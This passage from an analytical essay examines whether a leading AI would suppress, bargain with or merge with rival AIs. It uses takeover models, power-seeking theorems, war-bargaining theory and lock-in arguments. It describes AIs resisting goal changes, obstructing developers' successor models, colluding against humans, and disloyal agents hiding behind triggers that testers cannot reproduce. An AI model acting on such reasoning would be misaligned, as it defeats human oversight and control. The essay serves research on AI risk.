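- **Failed-takeover aversion**, or how much it dislikes the result of a failed attempt (the example gives defeat a value of 0).

Changing any one of these can change the decision. If success were certain but the attack required a deception that the AI rated at minus 6, restraint would score 95 and the attack 94.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AI takeover depends heavily on takeover being very easy. An AI that is almost sure to succeed can ignore how bad failure would be, and even slight ambition is enough to make it act. If it also has many different routes to takeover, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't cover. An AI with only a few routes and a real chance of failing has to weigh all five factors, and its developers have a better chance of blocking those routes.

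Carlsmith uses the example of an AI from Bostrom's book whose task is to make at least one paperclip. It takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If it is already 99.9 per cent sure, and a failed takeover would end with somebody melting the paperclip, it should try only if the chance of failure is below one in a thousand. Carlsmith finds the silliness of the example instructive because it shows how little Bostrom imagines an AI would lose by attempting takeover.

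An AI would also have to consider how much damage a successful attack would do. Carlsmith imagines someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom but can take it only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. A leading AI would be in a similar position if it could stop a rival only by destroying chip factories that it also needed.

MIRI's claim about rivals explicitly concerns an AI that could easily eliminate them. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would find humans easy to defeat because it would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking 10,000 times faster than normal. But a finished rival might have the same advantages, so this argument does much more to explain why an AI would stop humans from building a rival than why it would attack an existing one.

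### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues published a set of theorems meant to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. As Thorstad explains, the theorems model an agent that chooses actions to move between a finite number of states. Each state gives a reward, and later rewards may count for less. A state's power is roughly how well the agent could do from there on average, given uncertainty about what the rewards will be.

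One theorem shows that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here is measured across every possible way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Another theorem shows that, under certain conditions, choosing the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal.

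In a simple example, an agent can either shut down forever or enter a room with three other states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. A patient agent shuts down only in the 6 where shutdown has the reward of 4, and stays on in the other 18.

This result suggests that the agent will usually have a reason to stop a rival from switching it off. But the agent could do so by hiding, defending itself or attacking, and the model contains no rival that might respond. Turner and colleagues also say that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. As Thorstad points out, this is a conjecture extrapolated from their results, and they offer little argument for it.

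An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) divides the universe into regions. In the model, a superintelligence takes resources from regions whose condition doesn't matter to it whenever it can use them better elsewhere. A rival's territory could easily be such a region. Thorstad answers that the result depends on how much weight each region gets. If designers gave a high weight to the regions where humans live, the AI would move resources into them.

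We can't infer from this what a trained system will do. The 2021 theorems describe optimal behaviour when rewards are shuffled, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose and change them when they dislike the results. Carlsmith cites a comparison by the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but it doesn't follow that a particular car probably won't work. Training also doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue the reward it was trained on. MIRI regards this as a reason for alarm, because developers may aim for a harmless goal and get something else. The theorems don't settle how well developers can shape an AI's goals, which is a question for experiments.

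The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has studied what a superintelligence would want if we assume very little about its designers. According to Thorstad, he finds that such AIs would converge only on keeping their options open, keeping their present goals and leaving less of the future to chance. The last of these gives an AI some reason to suppress a capable rival, since a rival makes the future harder to predict. But Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Destroying another AI would have the same drawback.

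### Goals that give little or no motive

An AI with a bounded goal may have no use for more power. If it wants one working steelworks and has one, owning the rest of the world adds almost nothing. But as in the paperclip example, the AI might still want to make its steelworks slightly safer, so a bounded goal protects rivals only if attacking them has a noticeable drawback or risk.

Short-term goals offer similar protection, but companies want AI systems that can run projects for months. Carlsmith accepts that training AI systems to do this could produce goals that extend over a year or so. He thinks the classic argument's frequent assumption that an AI will care about the whole future of the universe is a weak point. A commenter on his framework replied that developers will also train AI systems to respect the law, avoid harming people and obey commands, and that at least some of these concerns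 have no time limit.

An AI that respects the law wouldn't break into a rival's data centre, but it could still buy up the chips the rival needs or win all its customers. An AI might also find a way round a rule it can't break. Carlsmith mentions that an AI constrained not to kill might not be constrained from designing another system to kill for it.

Thorstad suggests a broader safeguard: designers could have an AI estimate how likely humans would be to judge an action morally non-catastrophic, and make it ignore any action that scores too low. MIRI doubts that anyone knows how to give a superintelligence such a rule. It argues that present methods train an AI to behave in ways people approve of, and that behaving well when it can't take over doesn't show what it would do if it could.

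A deferential AI does what its owners tell it, so whether it suppresses anyone depends on its owners' motives rather than its own.

### Would it build its own successor?

An AI with a strong motive to suppress rivals should also be careful about improving itself, because a more capable successor with different goals would be the most dangerous rival it could have. Self-improvement serves an AI's goal only if the improved system keeps that goal. This condition applies both to the usual expectation that AI systems will improve themselves as fast as they can and to the claim by one of Bostrom's co-authors, quoted by Gizmodo, that self-improvement is a "convergent instrumental value" of almost any final goal.

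MIRI argues that an AI would resist having its goals changed, and that developers don't know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. If so, an AI might be no better than its developers at giving a successor the goals it intends. It could make exact copies of itself without much risk, and many fast copies could get a lot done. Building a successor that thinks better than it does would be riskier, because the changes required might also give the successor different goals.

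Suppose an AI could build a successor with an 80 per cent chance of sharing its goals, and that a successor with other goals would take everything. If the AI has no rivals, waiting is worth 100 and building the successor is worth 80, so it should wait unless the improvement would add more than a quarter to the value of control. Now suppose a competitor has a 40 per cent chance of overtaking the AI unless it builds the successor, which would end the threat. Waiting is now worth only 60, compared with 80 for building, so the AI builds a successor it doesn't fully trust.

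If the AI could suppress the competitor safely and easily, waiting would be worth 100 again. Uncertainty about its successor's goals therefore gives the AI another reason to suppress rivals, since it would then have as long as it needed to make sure of those goals. It might also have reason to obstruct its developers' work on the next model, because that model would be a successor whose goals it had no part in choosing. If it could neither stop the competitor nor make a deal with it, it would probably build the successor despite its doubts.

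## Would rival AI systems fight, bargain or merge?

In the examples so far, a leading AI could attack its rival or tolerate it. A capable rival could also offer the leader something in exchange for not attacking. If the leader would lose a tenth of its data centres in a fight, for instance, the rival might hand over a few of its own, which could leave both better off than fighting.

Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that both sides lose something in a war, so some division of what they want should suit both better than fighting. He imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. A fight is worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least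 $31.

Suppose that A would win a fight against B with probability p, and that by fighting A and B would lose shares a and b of the prize. A prefers a deal to fighting if it gets more than p − a, and B prefers a deal if A gets less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any deal between these limits, and such deals exist whenever fighting would cause any loss. This assumes that the two sides agree about p, that neither is risk-seeking, and that they can divide the prize however they like.

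Two rivals of very different strength can still make a deal, but it will be very unequal. If A would win 90 per cent of the time, a fight is worth $70 to A and minus $10 to B. A can demand anything from $70 to the whole $100, and B is still better off giving in than fighting. A bargain between a dominant AI and a weak rival might therefore look a lot like conquest, with the rival surrendering nearly everything before anyone attacks.

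### When conquest is cheap

If a fight cost each side only $1, both would accept only splits that gave each between $49 and $51. A small disagreement about who would win could then rule out every deal. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, an outline of how AI might concentrate power, gives two reasons why AIs might lose little by fighting. Strong people seldom take everything from weak ones because conquest takes a lot of resources, and because the most valuable thing to capture is often the other person, whose work is worth much less under slavery. An AI far stronger than its rivals could conquer them with few resources. It could also run copies of itself on the computers it captured, and so use them as well as their previous owner did.

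A weaker AI could make itself less worth attacking, for example by setting up its hardware to become useless if seized. Other AIs could punish an attacker, unless it gained enough from its first conquest to hold them all off. Hoffman also warns that a powerful AI may be vulnerable if it has put all its effort into production and trade, because a smaller AI that specialises in attack could strike before the powerful one builds any defences. AIs that would all prefer to trade in peace might therefore arm themselves.

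Even when conquest would be easy, both sides have reason to make a deal instead of fighting. A rival that is almost sure to lose should give up almost everything in advance, and the leader should accept, because it then avoids even the small losses of an attack. They would fight only if something prevented that deal.

### Why deals fail

Fearon considers three possible obstacles. One is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If both people in his example are certain of winning, each thinks a fight is worth $80, so no split of the $100 satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating their own strength. AIs could have the same difficulty. Suppose an AI's advantage is knowing of a flaw in its rival's software. It can't prove this without revealing the flaw, and the rival would then fix it.

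*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that private information explains some wars poorly. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know a good deal about each other's strength and determination, yet many civil wars last much longer. In 1939, Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler because it was growing more confident that it understood what he wanted. So two AIs that could measure each other's strength and determination perfectly might still fight.

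Another obstacle is a prize that nobody can divide. Fearon mentions the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. The final say over what happens in the world might be a similar prize for two AIs. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the others, since the sides could pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes don't explain war at all. In the $100 example, two sides that couldn't split the money could toss a coin for it. Each would get $50 on average, compared with $30 from fighting. But whoever lost the toss could still start a fight.

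This is a commitment problem, Fearon's remaining obstacle, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot be held to it later. Surprise attacks create another commitment problem. If whoever strikes first wins 80 per cent of the time, striking first is worth $60 to either side, and no split of $100 gives both of them $60. Both would gladly rule out surprise attacks if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

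Some concessions also make the other side stronger. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Computer chips that one AI gave another to keep the peace would have the same drawback, because the recipient could use them to demand more.

### A rival that is catching up

According to Powell, a large, rapid shift in power is the underlying cause of surprise attacks, dangerous concessions and wars to stop a rising power.

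Suppose two AIs divide one unit of resources in every period, and each values a unit in the next period at 0.95 of a unit now. One unit per period forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. If they fight, the winner gets every unit from then on, but each side permanently loses 0.1 of a unit per period. The stronger AI would win a fight today with probability 0.9, so attacking now is worth (0.9 − 0.1)/0.05 = 16 to it.

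Now suppose the leader's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 in the next period, because the rival is about to finish a much better model. The rival could then get (0.7 − 0.1)/0.05 = 12 by fighting, so it won't accept less, which leaves the leader with at most 8. Even if the rival lets the leader have the whole unit today, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.6 to the leader. That is less than it can expect from fighting now, so it attacks.

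Both sides could do better than this. The rival expects to get nothing from a fight today, because its 0.1 chance of winning only just offsets what it would lose by fighting. It would therefore gladly promise the leader all of today's unit and 80 per cent of every later one, a deal worth 16.2 to the leader and 3.8 to itself. But once the rival has caught up, it can get the equivalent of 60 per cent by fighting. It would then have no reason to leave the leader more than 40 per cent, and the leader can foresee this.

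If the leader's chance of winning falls only to 0.8, the rival can later get just 2 by fighting. Waiting can then be worth as much as 1 + 0.95 × 18 = 18.1 to the leader, so peace is possible. If the leader expects its chance to drop below about 0.69 in the next period, no believable offer will stop it from attacking.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side receives what it could get by fighting. Here the surplus is 20 − 16 − 0 = 4. If the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.3, the rival's expected payoff from fighting rises from 0 to 12. That rise is worth 11.4 today, which is more than the surplus, so bargaining fails. If the leader's chance falls only to 0.8, the rise is worth 1.9, which is less than the surplus.

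The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the leader's chance of winning still falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but in 24 equal steps. The leader can take everything for about the first 20 periods, while the rival is too weak to do better by fighting. The most the rival could secure by fighting later is worth about 3.6 today, which leaves up to 16.4 for the leader. That is slightly more than the 16 the leader would get by attacking, so they can make a deal.

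A leader therefore has most reason to suppress a rival that is about to become much stronger. A weak rival a month from a breakthrough may be in more danger than a strong one whose power isn't changing. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare" among states. They could be more common among AIs. A country needs years to build up its industry, but a developer that has finished training a better model can immediately start running many copies of it, if it has the chips. In a close race, each side might face this kind of shift whenever the other was about to finish a new model.

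### Could AIs make promises that hold?

The leader in the example attacks because it can't trust the rival's promise of 80 per cent. AIs might be able to make such a promise believable in ways that states can't, such as by letting the other side read their code.

Game theorists have a simple model of how rival AI systems could cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both be better off cooperating, but each gains by betraying, whatever the other does. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it chooses. A program could cooperate if the two are identical and betray otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

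This would be much harder for real AI systems. The rival would have to show that the code it handed over was the code it was running, that it had no other copies, and that nobody would retrain it later. Present systems also consist largely of billions of numbers produced by training, and researchers can't reliably read a system's intentions from them. Even if an AI could read those intentions, inspection might be dangerous for the rival, because the leader could copy its best ideas or look for weaknesses to attack. The rival might therefore have to give up much of its strength to prove that it would keep its word.

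The two AIs could instead build an overseer to enforce the deal. In a 2016 comment under his outline, Hoffman suggested that most of the AIs might agree to share power and jointly design an overseer that could take over any of them at will but would do nothing except enforce the agreement. In the example, it would step in if the rival tried to keep more than its 20 per cent. Both AIs would need to be sure that the overseer had the goals they agreed on, which may be as hard as building a trustworthy successor, although each could check the other's work. They would also have to finish it before the rival caught up.

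Rival AIs could also merge their goals. Hoffman describes a stronger AI that absorbs a weaker one holding 30 per cent of their combined resources. In return, the stronger AI changes itself so that it wants to spend up to 30 per cent of the total on what the weaker AI valued. Keeping its promise would then serve its own goals. In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, the most powerful American and Chinese systems make a deal and divide the world between them.

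Suppose two AIs merge, one of which wants steel and the other mathematical proofs, and the merged AI gives steel a weight of 0.7 and proofs a weight of 0.3. If a unit of resources produces one unit of either, every unit spent on steel scores 0.7 and every unit spent on proofs scores 0.3, so the merged AI spends everything on steel. The weaker partner would do better to insist on a fixed share of the resources than on a weight in the goal.

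### Is a merger a singleton?

One of Hoffman's readers, Owen Cotton-Barratt, said he would count a world as a singleton if actors who began with different goals cooperated so well that they consistently acted in a unified way. Hoffman conceded that the line between such a world and a very cooperative multipolar one is blurry.

By Bostrom's definition, a merger of all the strongest AIs would usually be a singleton, and so would an overseer that could take over any of them, even if it only enforced one treaty. If two AIs merged but a third of similar strength stayed out, the world would still be multipolar.

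Successful bargaining could therefore produce the outcome that the original argument predicts, a lasting order that keeps everyone else out. The partners would have no reason to suppress each other, but they might have more reason to suppress outsiders, because a new power could upset their settlement. Humans would be among the outsiders unless some of the AIs represented them.

Sceptics doubt that AIs would unite so easily. Today's systems can't merge. If AIs gradually learn to coordinate, people should see power concentrating and have time to respond. Even copies of one model may not act as a unit, since each might care about what happens to itself in particular. Much of the difficulty of coordinating comes from having to communicate and combine efforts without waste, and reasoning better about when to cooperate doesn't remove that difficulty.

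These doubts make a single merged AI less likely without making peace more likely. If two AIs can't merge or enforce a promise, they are in the same situation as in Powell's example, and the leading AI may attack because they couldn't merge.

The same sceptics reply that AIs could trade under a system of laws, as people do, and get rich without the waste and risk of war. Wealth and military power are also unequal today, but it is rare for anyone to hold more than 80 per cent of either. This is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on the laws holding when somebody becomes strong enough to ignore them. A commenter cited Sulla, the Roman general who used his army to crush his political opponents, and Napoleon's coup of 1799.

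### Coalitions against a leader

Whether one AI ends up in control or many coexist depends partly on how fast a leader can turn a small lead into a large one. If training a better model takes four months and the nearest competitor is eight months behind, the leader can finish two rounds of improvement before the competitor reaches the leader's current level. Two rounds may not be enough to defeat anyone, especially if each brings smaller gains than the last. If each round took a day, the same lead would allow about 240 rounds.

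A leader that can beat any single rival may lose to several at once. In strategy games, a large empire grows faster than a small one and should eventually win, but human opponents see this coming and join forces. Suppose the leader has a strength of 40 and three rivals have 20 each, or 60 together. If everyone doubles in strength each year, the rivals stay ahead. But if the leader triples each year while the others double, the two sides are equal at 120 after one year, and the leader is ahead by 360 to 240 after two.

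The rivals therefore know they will be stronger than the leader for less than a year. This is Powell's problem again, with the leader as the rising power. The leader could promise not to use its future advantage against them, but they would have little reason to believe it, so an alliance formed to prevent domination may have to strike first.

Such an alliance could also be permanent. In 2023 the researcher Dan Hendrycks proposed one in which AIs with different goals, and the humans who helped them, would act together against any AI that tried to dominate the rest. He called it an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a power that people obey in return for protection.

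The model is the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's "reverse dominance hierarchy". Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Humans are harder to dominate because weaker people can band together against a bully and weapons reduce the advantage of physical strength.

An AI Leviathan, a group of AIs that jointly keeps each member in check, works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined. If five members have strengths of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15, the other four can stop the strongest by 70 to 30. If the strongest grows to 80 and the rest don't grow, their combined 70 is no longer enough. Hendrycks acknowledges this weakness and notes that power and resources often gather at the top. His proposal also requires AIs that cooperate well, and they could use the same ability to collude against humans.

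The coalition also has to notice a would-be dominator in time, as do states that try to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Hoffman adds that a failed attempt to stop a leading project could make it rush ahead and neglect safety. Some coalition members might also oppose the leader only because they hope to take its place.

To keep power divided, the members of even a successful Leviathan would have to keep watching for anyone who tried to rise above them. A world of many AIs could therefore involve as much suppression as a world with one. But the coalition would suppress attempts to dominate, and might leave its members free to grow as long as none outgrew the rest.

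Defences against hostile AIs, such as good computer security, would make it harder for a dangerous AI to disable its competitors, but also harder for a well-behaved leader to disable a dangerous AI. People who fear a single ruler more than many competing AIs should welcome both effects. But competition is also dangerous, because AIs that put all their resources into growth may overtake those that spend some on helping humans.

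### Tolerated but kept small

The argument that a misaligned AI would usually cooperate with humans or avoid them relies on examples of how species treat each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because they catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops, mostly swim away from jellyfish, and ignore plankton. A more capable AI would find it easier to destroy humans, but also easier to trade with them or avoid them, so greater capability doesn't show which it would choose.

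That is a fair point about capability, but none of these species is about to become a rival. Jellyfish, for example, will be no more dangerous next year than now, so Powell's reason for attacking doesn't apply to them. The comparison fits humans better once the AI has taken away their ability to build another AI.

An AI could do the same to weaker AIs, tolerating them but never letting them become strong enough to threaten it. In the worked example, suppose the leader can keep its chance of winning at 0.9 forever. The rival then gains nothing by fighting, and the leader could give it 0.05 of every unit and keep 0.95. That is worth 19 to the leader, compared with 16 for attacking. The leader no longer needs to rely on the rival's promises because it controls how strong the rival can become.

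Watching and restricting the rival takes resources, and if it takes more than 0.15 per period, the leader has less than 0.8 left and would do better to attack. Powell describes a similar route to war between states, in which eliminating a threat once can take fewer resources than deterring it forever. A reliable way to limit a rival's growth with few resources could therefore keep the leader from destroying it.

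*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity could well end up in this position if companies soon build AGI. A superintelligence with mature technology could give people excellent lives using few resources, since it would be short only of matter and energy. But humans would get a tiny share of the reachable universe, about four billion galaxies by the post's estimate, and could never grow to match the strongest AIs.

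The prediction assumes that the AIs care about humans at least slightly. The post compares them to people, who probably wouldn't want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it took few resources and was completely safe. One commenter thought the balance very fragile, because humans would die out if the AIs cared a little less and would get a real share of power if they cared a little more. Another repeated Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire, who could easily spare you a few dollars but doesn't give them to you. Someone replied that people do spend something on preserving endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity alive.

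The post also suggests that early AGIs might stop anyone from building a superintelligence because they would be unsure whether it would share their goals. If enough influential AGIs agreed, they could enforce a decades-long pause, even against the companies that built them. A commenter found this unlikely because it requires AGIs to prefer their present values to those of a smarter successor. The commenter expected AGIs to push for faster progress instead.

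## Could a dominant AI keep rivals down, and for how long?

A leader that tolerates weak rivals has to keep them weak year after year, and a leader that destroys its rivals has to stop new ones from appearing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue in detail that AI would make this possible for a very long time. They make three claims, all of which take for granted that AGI exists:

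1. People could store a detailed description of almost any set of values far into the future without losing any of it.
2. With enough investment, they could build an institution out of AI systems that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped it.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

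They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, so the argument doesn't require superintelligence. They assume what they call a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic power and tries to keep it. They also assume that this institution can produce any number of loyal AI agents whose goals stay fixed.

These assumptions don't cover how anyone would become dominant. Finnveden and colleagues also decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so their argument applies better to people who own AI than to an AI that rules by itself. But an AI ruler could use most of the same methods, with copies of itself as the loyal agents.

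### Storing a goal and sticking to it

The first claim relies on digital error correction. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular bit wrong in a given year. If an institution keeps three copies and resets each bit to the majority value once a year, the chance that a particular bit is wrong after the check is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it is about one in 100,000. The same method can protect computation from errors. Several machines carry out each step, and the next step uses the most common answer. Keeping copies on different continents also protects against fires and earthquakes.

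This works only if the errors are independent. If every copy contains the same flaw, a vote among them will preserve it.

People can disagree about what a text means even when every word is preserved, as Americans do about their constitution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind that understands the goal and starting a fresh copy whenever a hard case comes up. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court.

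The institution would also need AI systems whose goals match its own, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find this easier than today's developers do. Its agents would need only human-level ability, and their values could differ slightly from the intended ones. It could also spend decades studying each system, because it could ban less careful competitors. But it would have that time only after becoming dominant. A developer in a close race would have to make its AI loyal before then, and if it failed, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world.

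Loyal systems might also change as they learn. Human values seem to be intertwined with everything else people know, and if the same is true of AI, new experience could shift its goals. An institution could respond by resetting its systems often. Some jobs, such as designing a new kind of reactor, take too long for that, but copies that had spent much less time on the problem could check each design before anyone built it.

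Voting among copies of an AI helps against random drift. If each of 21 copies has a 5 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is about one in a billion. But if all the copies read an argument that would persuade any of them, the vote will be wrong however many take part. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such arguments by giving up philosophy or even halting all technological progress.

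The copies might also split into factions. An exact copy of a person would probably care about its own happiness rather than the original's, so copying a loyal person wouldn't produce a united government. AI systems designed to share one goal would avoid this problem, but after years in different jobs they might interpret the goal differently. The institution could have a central group of systems interpret the goal and make all the others follow its rulings.

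This would help more with honest disagreements than with an agent that hid its change of heart. Testers could simulate a crisis to see how the agent behaves, but a disloyal agent could wait for a signal that it would recognise and they couldn't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising agents closely whenever an unprecedented input like this appears, and reading their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution could understand its systems well enough to do this if it chose them partly for being easy to read and spent heavily on analysing them.

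### What the institution would have to control

A dominant institution could leave most of life alone. Finnveden and colleagues think it would need to stop others from getting weapons of mass destruction, building a competitor of similar economic or military strength, or leaving for parts of space it doesn't govern. It might also have to restrict ideas, but only those that could make its own AI systems disloyal. People could vote to change the laws if the institution's goals allowed it.

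An outsider would find it hard to build a rival army without the institution noticing. Destroying the institution would also be hard, because it could keep copies of everything important all over the world. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cyberattacks, since some hacks might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a divided one. An institution made of nearly identical AI systems would be especially exposed, because they would share the same flaws. It could use several designs instead, but then it would have to check the loyalty of each one separately.

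The institution would also have trouble monitoring an AI more capable than its own. If an outside AI designed a new kind of chemical plant, for example, the institution's AI might not see that the plant could also make a weapon. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by prohibiting anything better. It would then have to stop even a friendly AI if it couldn't understand what that AI was doing.

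The same problem applies to the institution's own upgrades. It could improve its systems slowly, with many copies of the old version checking each slightly better one, or stop improving them. If its most reliable AI were less capable than what others could build, the ban would have to keep everyone from building anything more capable than that AI.

### The cost of a watcher for everyone

To show that surveillance would be affordable, Finnveden and colleagues consider having a loyal AI watch each person all the time, a policy much more extreme than they think necessary. They use the 2022 price of about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably did at least as many calculations per second as a human brain.

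At that price, watching one person around the clock for a year would cost 10 × 24 × 365 = $87,600. Watching 8.2 billion people would cost about $718 trillion, roughly six times the world's annual output, so the policy was far from affordable in 2022. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be about $7 trillion, or about 6 per cent of world output, which a determined world government could pay.

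Running the equivalent of a brain for each person would cost about $72 trillion a year for every dollar of hourly rent. A hundredfold fall in price would cut that rent from $10 an hour to ten cents. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take between about 8 and 26 years. Manufacturers would also have to make many more chips. In 2022 there were enough to run only a few million AI systems of this size, so one for each person would require more than a thousand times as many.

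But the institution wouldn't need to watch everyone so closely, since most people couldn't build a rival AI. Watching only the ten million people best placed to build one would have cost about $880 billion even at 2022 prices, less than 1 per cent of world output. AGI might also make the world much richer, which would make surveillance easier to afford.

The calculation leaves out the AI systems that outsiders run, which they can copy too. Suppose the institution controls 90 per cent of the world's computing power and assigns a watcher of equal size to every outside system. The watchers would use a ninth of its computing power. If it controlled only half of the world's computing power, they would use all of it. Surveillance is therefore much more useful for keeping a large lead than for gaining one.

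### Which old weaknesses would AI remove?

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that no totalitarian state has come close to the dominance it would need to rule permanently. Finnveden and colleagues argue that past governments were unstable because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion, and that each of these might matter less in future.

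The clearest way AI could help a regime last is by removing the need for a successor when a leader dies. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in his 2008 essay on totalitarianism that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. According to a LessWrong post on world government, surveillance might prevent popular revolutions, but both countries changed from the inside after Stalin and Mao died. AI systems don't age, and copies of them could survive any accident or assassination. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

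An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that death matters less than this. He found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. The two findings are compatible because most dictators lose power before they grow old, whereas the communist parties kept power and changed course when their leaders died. Abolishing death would therefore most help a regime that had already dealt with its other threats.

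The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded and overthrew it. Other countries can also weaken a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system when they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. In a post on Econlib (2005), he wrote that a totalitarian state faces a dilemma. If it lets its future leaders learn about the outside world, they may stop believing in the system, but if it doesn't, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. He concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government.

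A world government would escape the dilemma because it would have no outside world. But AI alone doesn't create a world government. Finnveden and colleagues assume uncontested dominance, so their argument doesn't apply to a regime that automates its police but still has powerful neighbours.

New technology can favour new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such changes matter only when groups are fairly evenly matched, because an invention that suits outsiders slightly better won't let them catch up with a coalition that already controls almost everything. This argument is less convincing for AI than for printing presses. A much better AI might let outsiders catch up, so the institution's ban on superior AI would have to work every time.

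Technology could also force the institution to choose between its own goals. Suppose it wants to keep power, obey the population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new way of communicating led most people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of the three.

If a regime had automated its army and police, rebels could no longer hope for help from soldiers or police officers and would have to defeat the regime's forces in combat. The same automation would also help small groups that might use AI to stage a coup in the first place.

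Past rulers may also have used far more force than they needed. According to the abstract of Caplan's essay *The totalitarian threat*, totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. The brutality was mainly meant to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants. So the scale of Stalin's terror is a poor guide to how much suppression an AI-equipped ruler would need.

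MacAskill suggests that a dominant AI or its owners might hardly ever need to watch citizens or put down revolts. If most future beings are AI systems, their designers could make them sincerely support the regime. Parents or governments might one day choose the preferences of human children too.

In the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a sceptic asked how such a state could plausibly last more than a hundred generations. One commenter suggested that a world government might use genetic engineering to make people more docile. The government would still need another way to control anyone it hadn't engineered, including a rival AI.

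### Outgrowing everyone else

These arguments are about an institution that is already dominant. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country that led in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone.

If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson argues that this could change after AGI, because a country could use its output to make more robots and computers, which would produce still more output. In his simple model, output after t years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the country's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster.

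Suppose one bloc of countries produces 60 units a year, another produces 40, and each bloc's growth rate is k times its output, where k is 1/3,000. The larger bloc initially grows at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at about 1.3 per cent. After 45 years the larger bloc produces 600 units a year and the smaller 100. After 49 years they produce 3,000 and about 115, and the larger bloc's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 96 per cent.

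By then the larger bloc is growing by 100 per cent a year, and in year 50 the formula gives it infinite output, so the model must stop working before that. The argument depends on growth first becoming extremely fast. Davidson finds this plausible but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded among themselves, they would be the larger bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to pull ahead. The United States and its allies together have that much, and Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach it alone.

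Some members of a winning bloc might worry that the others will outgrow them next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Davidson takes more seriously the objection that followers can copy what the leader has to invent. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, built on training techniques from American companies. An American company with AGI would also make a lot of money by selling its services to German factories, which would then produce the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest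 of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, so even this peaceful route to dominance involves holding rivals back.

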